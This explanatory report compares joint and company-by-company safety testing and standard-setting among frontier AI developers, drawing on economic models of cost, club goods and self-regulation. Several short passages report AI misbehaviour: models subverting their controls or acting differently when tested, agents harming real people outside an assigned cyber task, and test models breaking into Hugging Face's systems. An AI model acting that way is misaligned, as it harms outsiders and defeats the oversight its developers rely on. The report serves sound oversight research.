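# Joint versus company-by-company safety testing and standard-setting among frontier AI developers

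## Safety testing, safety standards and the ways to organise them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, before release and increasingly during training, and keep written rules on what to do when a test finds one. A developer can do all of this alone, bring in outsiders it chooses, or turn to a shared body, an organisation that several developers fund or join and that tests or sets standards for all of them. Delegation means giving such a body a task and some say over the result, rather than only taking its advice.

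### What a safety test measures

A safety test measures whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards work. Safeguards are anything the developer puts in place to prevent harmful use of a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests.

In biology, the worry is that a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen or a toxin. Testers try to measure "uplift", the help a person gets from the model beyond what they already know. Chemistry tests rest on the same idea, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one called DualChem, which Scale AI built with a US government testing centre. It has 600 questions about procedures that have both good and bad uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got half the questions right, and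 the best got about 67%. Safeguards were often missing, since models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it most of the time.

Cyber tests look more like an exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told models to take administrative control of its research section. The models started without login credentials for the network, and AISI had planted no weaknesses in it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a model can do without them. The result is somewhat weaker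 because no human defenders were on duty and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Tests like this also take a long time to replace. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

Testers who check for misalignment are looking for a tendency rather than a skill. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that its developer did not intend. Apollo Research, which specialises in this kind of testing, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months and look for models that try to subvert the mechanisms keeping them, or their successors, under control. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), the team will study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether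 a purpose-built test can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A set of questions would reveal little, because Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they know they are being evaluated. A clean result may therefore only mean that the model recognised the test.

A related problem is that models learn tests that circulate widely. Scale kept DualChem's questions private for this reason, and its head of policy told FedScoop that governments need their own tests. This is an argument for letting someone other than the developer hold at least some of the questions.

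### What a standard adds, and what an audit examines

A test result alone doesn't commit anyone to any action. A score of 67% on DualChem, for example, doesn't establish whether a model is fit for release. Someone has to decide, preferably beforehand, which score is too high and what happens if a model reaches it. A safety standard is a written rule that specifies what must be tested, how to test it, and which safeguards each result requires.

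Standards also define terms. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) gets around its controls during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their central term, the "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. If an attacker hid instructions in a text that the agent read, its actions count as instructed and the agent is not treated as the primary cause. Without a shared definition, two companies could honestly log the same event differently. The practices also call for a risk assessment before each training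 run, but the company's own leadership decides whether the run may start.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company sets the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and in the extreme case it commits not to develop or deploy the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers, so at least that many had published one by the end of 2025.

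Once a company has made promises of this sort, outsiders can audit the company as well as test the model. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it said it would, whether those tests were any good, and whether its decisions followed the results. The nonprofit lab Transluce has agreed to do something close to this at OpenAI, in a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, reading transcripts of past runs and internal safety documents. They may also run some tests of their own, so auditing and testing can overlap. The distinction still matters because how well a company is run does not determine whether its model is dangerous.

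### Five arrangements, from least to most joint

The table sets out who does what in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the model | Who writes the test | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | The developer | Its own staff | The developer | The developer |
| Outside evaluator working with one developer | Usually the developer, in fees or in computing power | The evaluator, as far as the developer allows | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The developer; the evaluator can publish within limits |
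| Cross-company testing | Each developer, for the tests it runs | A competitor, with limited access | The competitor | The model's owner |
| Shared body for information and advice | The members | Each developer's own staff | Each developer, with common advice | Each developer |
| Shared body that tests, sets rules and disciplines | The members | The body's staff | The body | The body, through penalties on members |

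Other forms of safety testing build on in-house testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. In-house testers can see whatever they need, and the company can act on their findings without asking anyone. OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposed a fairly modest remedy in which a company would state, before a training run, which internal teams and outside bodies will do the testing, with what resources, and how many weeks they will get.

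An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. Testing is still company-by-company if each developer picks its own evaluators and agrees the terms with them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as outside evaluators. They may see much more than outsiders used to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that their access can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment.

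Transluce is taking no fee, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. But the terms limit Transluce's independence. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for further access, and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and those results go to the board committee instead. Transluce can, however, report which requests OpenAI turned down and how that affected its conclusions.

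Critics disagree about how valuable these arrangements are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but notes that they lack the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. These views can both be right, since an evaluator on these terms can find real problems but cannot make the company fix them. Outsiders also cannot easily compare its findings with those of an evaluator who saw different things at another company.

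In cross-company testing, a developer's models are evaluated by a competitor, an approach OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025. A rival developer already has skilled testers and a set of tests, which an outside group may have to build up from nothing. But a company would be especially reluctant to show a rival its source code, so the tester is likely to work with the model from the outside, perhaps with some safeguards relaxed.

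The two remaining arrangements both involve a shared body. One kind of body only exchanges information and advice, as the industry's Frontier Model Forum does. It takes members' money and staff time, but they are free to ignore its recommendations. The other kind, a self-regulatory organisation, makes rules for its members and can penalise them even when they dislike its findings, often under a government regulator. Frontier AI does not have a self-regulatory organisation yet. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the US government may permit the industry to set one up. Under a separate White House accord, the leading developers have promised outside auditors by the end of 2026.

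### Where the government testers fit

Two government bodies already test models from several developers, and neither fits neatly into the table. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The British one is AISI, which built Zero Energy. Both are taxpayer-funded, write their own tests and get access to some models before public release. Under the current voluntary agreements, neither can stop a release.

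Five developers have testing agreements with the American centre, CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI came first, in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated their terms, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

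The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. It has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A developer that submits a model therefore informs the government, but not necessarily the public or its competitors.

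Britain's institute has more money but less power over the companies, nearly all of which are foreign. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to compel access. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked the developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not give a full list (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The Zero Energy results show that AISI has OpenAI's newest models too. AISI wrote in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1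 model, and Narayan's statement did not settle whether that had changed.

AISI had also interrupted some of its own work. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and monitoring. AISI was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. When any shared tester stops, for political or technical reasons, every developer that relied on it loses a check.

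The two bodies have powers similar to those of an outside evaluator, because the developer decides what to hand over and what to do about the findings. Like a joint body, each can put several companies' models through the same test, but the developers do not run either body and have not delegated any decision to it.

### Who tests, and who sets the standard

Neither government body currently claims the power to make binding rules for developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements. AISI hopes that best practice worked out with developers could later inform formal standards. A company can therefore open its models to a common tester and still write its own rules.

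A developer can also write rules for the people who test its models. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. The opposite split is just as workable: a developer could run every test in-house against a standard written by a shared body. Choosing between joint and company-by-company arrangements therefore involves two choices: who tests the models, and who sets the standard for what must be tested and what a bad result requires.

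## Cost, flexibility, size and company-specific risk in theory

A developer can weigh the two choices separately, since handing over a test and handing over a rule carry different costs. For either task, delegation makes sense if what the company saves and gains is worth more than what it gives up. Written out, a company delegates a task when:

(F − wJ) + B > k + dv + r

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
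| F | What the company would spend on doing the task alone |
| J | What the shared body spends on doing it for all its members |
| w | The company's share of J |
| B | The value to the company of added credibility and of lower common risk |
| k | The cost of coordinating with the other members and guarding secrets |
| d | The days of delay that delegation adds |
| v | What one day of delay costs the company |
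| r | The cost of the extra tests that the company's own risks require |

All the sums have to cover the same period, such as one year or one model release. The cash saving is F − wJ, where F includes only money that the company would stop spending. If a developer joins a shared body but keeps its whole testing team, the team's salaries do not count towards F.

B is much harder to quantify. Common risk is the risk that all developers face together, including the damage one company's accident does to the rest. A shared body may lower this risk, but a company gets much of the benefit even if it stays out and lets the others pay, so it may be tempted to free-ride. Only the part of the benefit that depends on the company's own decision to join counts towards B.

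Some of B is legal protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable practice, so a voluntary standard can matter in court even if no law requires it. It also argues that good safety documentation lowers a developer's exposure to liability. But a developer that followed a lax industry standard could still be found negligent. In a 1932 case the paper cites, the operator of a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached its duty of care, although tugboats commonly went without one.

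On the other side of the rule, r is the cost of testing for company-specific risk, which comes from one developer's own models, products or security and which a common test may miss. A company that delegates and skips these extra tests saves r but keeps the risk. The rule also covers only the company's own interest, and a developer can have good commercial reasons to stay out of a body that the public would want it to join.

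### An example with invented figures

Suppose three large and five small developers are considering a shared testing body. All figures are invented. Each company would spend $20 million to test on its own, while the body would cost $30 million in total, plus $1 million per member for coordination. Delegating testing to the body would add five days before a release.

| | Each large firm | Each small firm |
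|---|---|---|
| Share of the body's cost (w) | 25% | 5% |
| Fee (wJ) | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Saving (F − wJ) | 12.5 | 18.5 |
| Coordination and secrecy (k) | 1 | 1 |
| Delay (dv) | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Extra tests (r) | 4 | 2 |
| Total cost of delegating (k + dv + r) | 15 | 3.5 |

If B is zero, the large firms stay out because they would save 12.5 and lose 15. The small firms join because they would save 18.5 and lose 3.5. The large firms would also join if B were above 2.5, or if the body were faster and delegation added three days rather than five, which would reduce their loss to 11.

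The small firms' low fee depends on the large firms paying the other 75%. If the large firms stay out and the body still costs 30, each small firm's fee rises fourfold to 6. Each would still join, since it would save 14.

A small firm that would otherwise not test at all, however, has no F to save, so membership adds a new expense of 5, made up of the 1.5 fee and 3.5 in other costs. It will stay out unless B is worth more than that. If a government or its customers require membership, it has to pay anyway. The same body can therefore help one small company and burden another, depending on whether they were already testing. The public may well want the company that wasn't testing to start, but its larger rivals would also gain from its higher costs.

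As a group, the eight companies would do better with the shared body. Eight separate programmes cost 160 in total. The joint programme costs 30, and the members' coordination, delay and extra tests add 62.5, for a total of 92.5. The large firms refuse only because of how the members divide the bill. If each large firm paid 15% and each small firm 11%, all eight would be better off than with separate programmes, even if B were zero.

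### Sharing the bill

In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), the economist James Buchanan analyzed how many people should share a good that is neither wholly private nor open to unlimited numbers. Essential Scholars (2023) explains the theory with a swimming pool. More members lower the cost for each, but a pool of a given size suits only so many swimmers. The best pool size and the best number of members depend on each other, so Buchanan solved for both at once.

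The best size for a testing body would depend on the task. A set of biology questions does not wear out when another company's model answers it, although every extra member adds some risk that the questions leak. Running the tests is more prone to crowding. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often have to share one connection to a model and reach its usage cap before they finish a thorough evaluation. It could make sense for all the developers to write tests together and for smaller groups, or single companies, to run them.

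*Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, explains that Buchanan also saw clubs as a way to set individual prices, so that each member pays exactly what it wants to pay. The 15% and 11% fees in the example are prices of this kind. But an outsider cannot observe what membership is worth to each company, so a large developer that expects a discount if it threatens to stay away has an incentive to exaggerate what a day of delay costs it.

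### What safety tests cost

Running an existing test is often cheap. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) put the cost of running Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, at $197 on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and under $2 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Tests of agents cost more, because an agent works through many steps and its results vary from run to run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. Testing nine models on nine agent benchmarks cost about $40,000. Running each test eight times, which a statistically credible result might need, would cost roughly $320,000. Most of these tests measure general ability, but safety tests of agents are expensive for the same reasons.

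Computing costs also depend on how thorough the tester wants to be. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones until testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrower cyber tests needed 10 million or more. A tester with a small budget may therefore report that a model can't do a task when it only ran out of tokens. But a long run isn't always expensive, as GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap runs through the Zero Energy network showed.

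Designing a good test costs far more. The evaluator METR (2026) reports that a biology laboratory trial run by the research group Active Site in the summer of 2025 cost $1.9 million. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that resemble the making of a virus. Half had only the internet, and half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant, though the people with models tended to get further through the individual steps.

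Audits are a separate expense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates their cost at several levels of depth, "with very high uncertainty". In a limited audit, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. In a moderate audit, the auditor spends months gathering its own evidence and repeats some of the company's tests. The deepest audits, which give the auditor continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year.

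| Item | Cost | Would sharing reduce it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Cybench run on GPT-4.5 | $197 | No, each model needs its own run | *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* |
| One PaperBench run | About $9,500 | No, each model needs its own run | Hugging Face |
| One unpublished software flaw, for a hard cyber test | $50,000–100,000 | Yes, while the flaw stays secret | Axios |
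| Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions | About $0.4 million | Yes | METR |
| LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks | $2.9 million | Yes | METR |
| Laboratory trial with 153 novices | $1.9 million | Mostly | METR |
| Limited audit of one developer | $300,000–600,000 | Very little | Brundage and colleagues |
| Moderate audit of one developer | $1 million or more | Very little | Brundage and colleagues |

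A developer paying on its own for a laboratory trial, a test suite as expensive as LAB-Bench, a moderate audit and the repeated agent sweep would spend about $6 million. This total is well below the invented F of 20, but it excludes misalignment tests, simulated networks and the developer's own testing staff. An F of 20 is possible, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

In this example, a large developer gains little from sharing costs alone. If three companies split the $1.9 million trial equally, each pays about $0.63 million and saves about $1.27 million by not running its own. At the invented delay cost of $2 million per day, a 15-hour delay would cancel that saving. At a small firm's $0.1 million per day, it would take nearly 13 days. Unless shared tests cost much more than this one, large developers would need another reason to join, such as credibility.

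Testers could also cut costs without a shared body. Hugging Face complains that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because none of them publishes results in a form the others can reuse. It recommends a common format for complete test records. That would save some of the money a shared body would save, with very little coordination, although developers could hardly publish full records of a test on pathogens.

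### Size

Size matters mainly because it affects v. California and New York both set the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" at more than $500 million a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. It would lose less than that by delaying a new model, since customers can keep paying for the old one. The $2 million in the example therefore fits a company well above the threshold, and a developer with many billions in revenue could lose much more.

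Fixed costs push in the other direction. A test suite costs about the same to build for a company with one model as for a company with ten, so it takes a bigger share of a small developer's budget. The overall burden is less clear. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that even the strictest rules then under discussion in Europe would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. That estimate is old and predates expensive agent tests, but it suggests that testing need not be ruinous for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

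METR considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a large trial, a bigger obstacle than cost. The laboratory trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. A large developer could spare four people more easily than a small one, so for small companies the strongest reason to take part in joint testing may be access to a team they could not hire.

### Flexibility and delay

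Developers leave little time for outside tests before a release. Some evaluators told Axios that they now get days with a model beforehand, where they used to get weeks. A careful laboratory trial takes longer than that, and METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. It proposes separating trials from the release schedule. A team would run one about every six months, on several companies' models at once, and use the results to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. Delegation would then add almost no delay, so d would be close to zero and even a large developer would lose little by joining. METR adds the condition that the release must be reversible to a meaningful degree. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

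Standards raise a different problem because members have to agree on them. Economists have studied this mostly with compatibility standards, the technical rules that let one company's equipment work with another's. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee, which negotiates before anyone commits, with a market in which one company moves first and the others follow. In their model, the committee is slower but more likely to end in agreement, and it does better than the market even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which members can act alone while the committee negotiates, does better than either. For AI, that would mean a developer publishing its own standard without waiting for the shared body, and the body adopting it later if other developers follow.

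Standard-setting committees can be very slow. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) describes standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up, and shows that the wait can be excessive. Waiting can select for quality, but *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) finds that choosing at random straight away is sometimes better. It also considers letting a neutral party break the deadlock, a role that a government agency might play for AI developers.

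The best measurements come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the voluntary organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied 2,601 proposals submitted to it between 1993 and 2003. Successful standards took 774 days on average. Documents that went through the same process but did not receive the IETF's endorsement took 595 days, perhaps partly because they were simpler. Simcoe used them as a comparison group, reasoning that people gain little from blocking a document that binds no one. He found that each additional percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee added 7.8 days to a standard. That participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation.

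Simcoe attributes delay to companies fighting over whose proposal is chosen. In his model, delay can be worthwhile because proposals improve over time, but it becomes excessive if members profit from having their own proposal chosen and cannot easily compensate the losers. AI developers would face a similar conflict, because a standard modelled on one company's existing tests would save that company work and force its rivals to redesign theirs.

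The comparison with AI is also weaker because AI developers have less need to agree. Devices that follow different protocols can't exchange data, but two developers can run completely different safety tests and both still sell their models. The pressure to agree has to come from elsewhere, such as customers who want comparable results or a government deadline. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may be an example of deadline pressure. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft it, and Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that it came out in July 2025 rather than in May as planned. That is still quick by the IETF's standards, and the legal rules that the code supports were due to take effect three weeks later.

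A late standard also does less damage than a late test. If a shared body needs two years to agree on a rule, its members can keep releasing models under their own rules. They go two years without a common standard, and the standard may be out of date when it arrives. For a commercial developer, that is much less harmful than waiting two years, or even two weeks, to release its new model.

### Company-specific risk and secrets

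Transaction cost theory, which the economist Oliver Williamson developed from the 1970s onwards, explains why companies make some things themselves and buy others. Buying is usually better if many suppliers can make a product to a standard specification. A company tends to keep in-house any work that depends on knowledge or equipment useful only for dealings between that company and one supplier. Once a supplier has invested in such knowledge or equipment, either side can exploit the other's dependence, and no contract can cover every situation. Long-term contracts and joint ventures fall between buying and working in-house, and so would a shared testing body.

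AI evaluators already depend on developers in this way. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A shared body might have a stronger position if its members promised access when they joined, since a company that wanted to deny it access would have to leave.

A shared body could make k smaller or larger. Brundage and colleagues note that developers and outside assessors currently negotiate a separate, confidential contract for each engagement, so common terms could save a lot of bargaining. But they warn that information may leak between companies that share an auditor. They suggest using staff who work on the developer's premises, or "clean teams" that take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Anthropic and AISI have also tried software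 that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material hidden from the other, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

How much these problems matter depends on how similar the task is across companies. Biology tests are probably the best candidates for delegation, because the facts about a pathogen are the same whichever company's model is being tested, and researchers already reuse each other's tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) drew on seven sets of tasks, including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Without a joint programme, people may well pay for similar work twice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that used only OpenAI's models and addressed much the same question as the trial with three companies' models.

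Even in biology, a joint test leaves some work for each developer. The three-company trial ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so it measured what the models could do but not how well each company's filters worked. Participants could also switch freely between models, which makes it hard to say how much each one helped. Adding another model to such a trial is cheap, as METR says, but measuring each model's effect separately would need a separate group of participants for each, which costs more.

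Incident reports are also similar across companies. California's law lists the kinds of incident that developers must report, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). New York allows 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Every large developer has to meet both deadlines, so one shared form would save all of them work. The form would not delay releases, and companies could agree on it without revealing secrets.

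Agents are much harder to test jointly, because their abilities depend on the tools and computing budget that a company gives them. Hugging Face cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the testers set up the agent. When AISI raised the budget for one recent model from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of cyber task that the model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human working time to about four hours. A shared test with one standard set-up would make companies easier to compare, but it could badly underestimate the abilities of an agent that a developer runs with better tools and a bigger budget. A developer with such agents would have a high r.

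Internal security is the most difficult case for joint testing. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, and that risk also depends on the company's computer systems and decision-making. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A joint test shortly before release would have come too late. An auditor has to examine each company's systems almost from scratch, so a shared body would save its members little on inspections. It could still write one security standard for all of them and let each developer hire its own auditor to check compliance.

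## Incentives inside a body run by its members

If several developers join a shared body and elect its board, they indirectly decide how hard its tests are, how often it investigates members and what happens to members that fail. Each developer wants the others to be careful but wants its own models to pass quickly. Economists have studied this conflict mostly in finance, technical standards and insurance. Their conclusions differ, largely because they make different assumptions about who can see a member's carelessness and who bears the consequences.

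### Free riding on a shared reputation

Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one company's product. A company that cuts corners therefore benefits from its competitors' caution, and those competitors share the damage if something goes wrong.

In a hypothetical industry of five equal developers, an accident at any one of them would cost the industry $10 billion in lost business, or $2 billion each. For $30 million a year, a developer can cut its own yearly chance of causing an accident by one percentage point. That saves the industry $100 million a year on average but saves the developer only $20 million, so it doesn't spend the money. If all five spent it, each would save an average of $100 million a year, but a developer that left the work to the other four would still save $80 million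 and spend nothing.

The result depends on the developer's size. A developer with half of the industry's business would save $50 million a year from its own precautions, and would take them whatever the others did. The larger a developer is, therefore, the more reason it has to set up a shared body rather than leave that to others.

Companies may also slow development without any shared body if the danger is great enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, while knowledge of how to make it safe advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the simplest case, this risk is constant. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and safety knowledge advances at half the top development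 speed. If both firms develop only as fast as safety knowledge advances, their profits grow by 5% a year, so both earn more this way if racing carries a disaster risk above 5% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk and only pacing is stable at high risk. At intermediate risk both are stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so both firms may still race. A shared body could help there by giving each firm a reason to expect restraint from the other. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, which is an argument for letting a shared body see unreleased models. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, so a risk that the public would find intolerable could still be too low to slow them down.

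*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar pair of outcomes in data protection. Companies all govern data well if customers can compare them; otherwise they all govern it badly, and none gains by improving alone. Companies that imitate successful competitors start governing data well once enough others do, and enforcement produces this change fastest when it starts with the most visible companies.

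### Who wants the badge

Membership can also signal to customers that a developer is careful. Careless developers gain the most from this signal because it makes them look like the careful ones. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose customers pay a premium of 10 for a model they know to be safe and nothing extra for an unsafe one. Six careful developers and two careless ones hold a badge that the body awards without checking. Customers who go by the badge alone will pay an extra 7.5, because three-quarters of the holders are careful. A careless developer gains that 7.5, but a careful one with a convincing safety record of its own could earn 8 or 9 by leaving, and the badge is worthless once the careful developers have left.

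The body can prevent adverse selection by inspecting applicants and expelling members that fail. A law that makes every developer join also ends it, as Trout notes in the case of insurance. But customers learn nothing from a badge that every developer has to carry, so a compulsory body would have to publish separate results for each member.

### Lax enforcement and the threat of government

Even a body with the power to punish may choose to use it rarely. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation, such as a stock exchange, that polices fraud, and assumes that it aims to maximise its members' welfare. In the model, the organisation investigates less often than customers would like.

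Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) explain and quantify these incentives in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*. An agent makes an investment for a client, who can't see how well it did. The agent can falsely report a poor result and keep the difference. Investigations and fines would deter this, but if investigations are rare, the client has to pay a large success fee to keep the agent honest. As members of the self-regulatory body, agents therefore profit from weak enforcement, until high fees drive too many clients away.

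In the main version of the example, an investment pays 200 if it succeeds and 20 if it doesn't. The body moves first, and the government then decides whether to add investigations. Each investigation costs the government four times as much as it costs the body. The fees and client shares below follow from the example's assumptions.

| Share of poor results the body investigates | Success fee | Clients who take part | Members' payoff with no government | Government's best reply | Members' payoff after the reply |
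|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 15% | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 83 | 37% | 17 | Investigate a further 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 20 | 50% | 11 | Do nothing | 11 |

If the government stays out, the members choose 32% and earn 17. If the government is ready to step in, choosing 32% earns them only 10, so they do better by choosing 67%. The body then does exactly as much as the government would have done by itself, and the government never has to investigate anyone.

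Van Koten and Ortmann tested this on 168 people in a Prague laboratory, who played the body or the government for ten rounds. In the last few rounds, 50–60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with 11% for random play. By the end, those playing the government nearly always chose the best reply, while those playing the body had more trouble predicting what the government would do. The players could see the payoffs, so the experiment mostly shows that people can learn to respond to a threat they fully understand, and it can't show whether a real government's threat is believable.

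A government's threat to investigate is weaker when investigating is expensive for it. When Van Koten and Ortmann set the government's cost at 5.5 times the body's, the body needed to investigate only 54% of poor results to keep the government out. This is a problem for AI because the US testing centre is small and can't block a release, so a body that faced only this centre could satisfy it by doing fairly little.

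Clients in the model can protect themselves by paying a higher fee or staying away, but a stranger harmed in an AI accident can do neither, so weak enforcement would do more damage in AI than in the model. However, the model leaves out shared reputation, which gives developers a reason to police each other if they expect to suffer for each other's accidents.

A shared body could also weaken checks that already work. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) compare investigations with reputational penalties, in which clients punish an agent for bad results. They find that the threat of investigation by a members' body can displace these penalties, which helps the agents and can leave clients worse off. Something similar could happen if customers stopped asking a developer hard questions because it belonged to a respected body.

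### Choosing a lenient certifier

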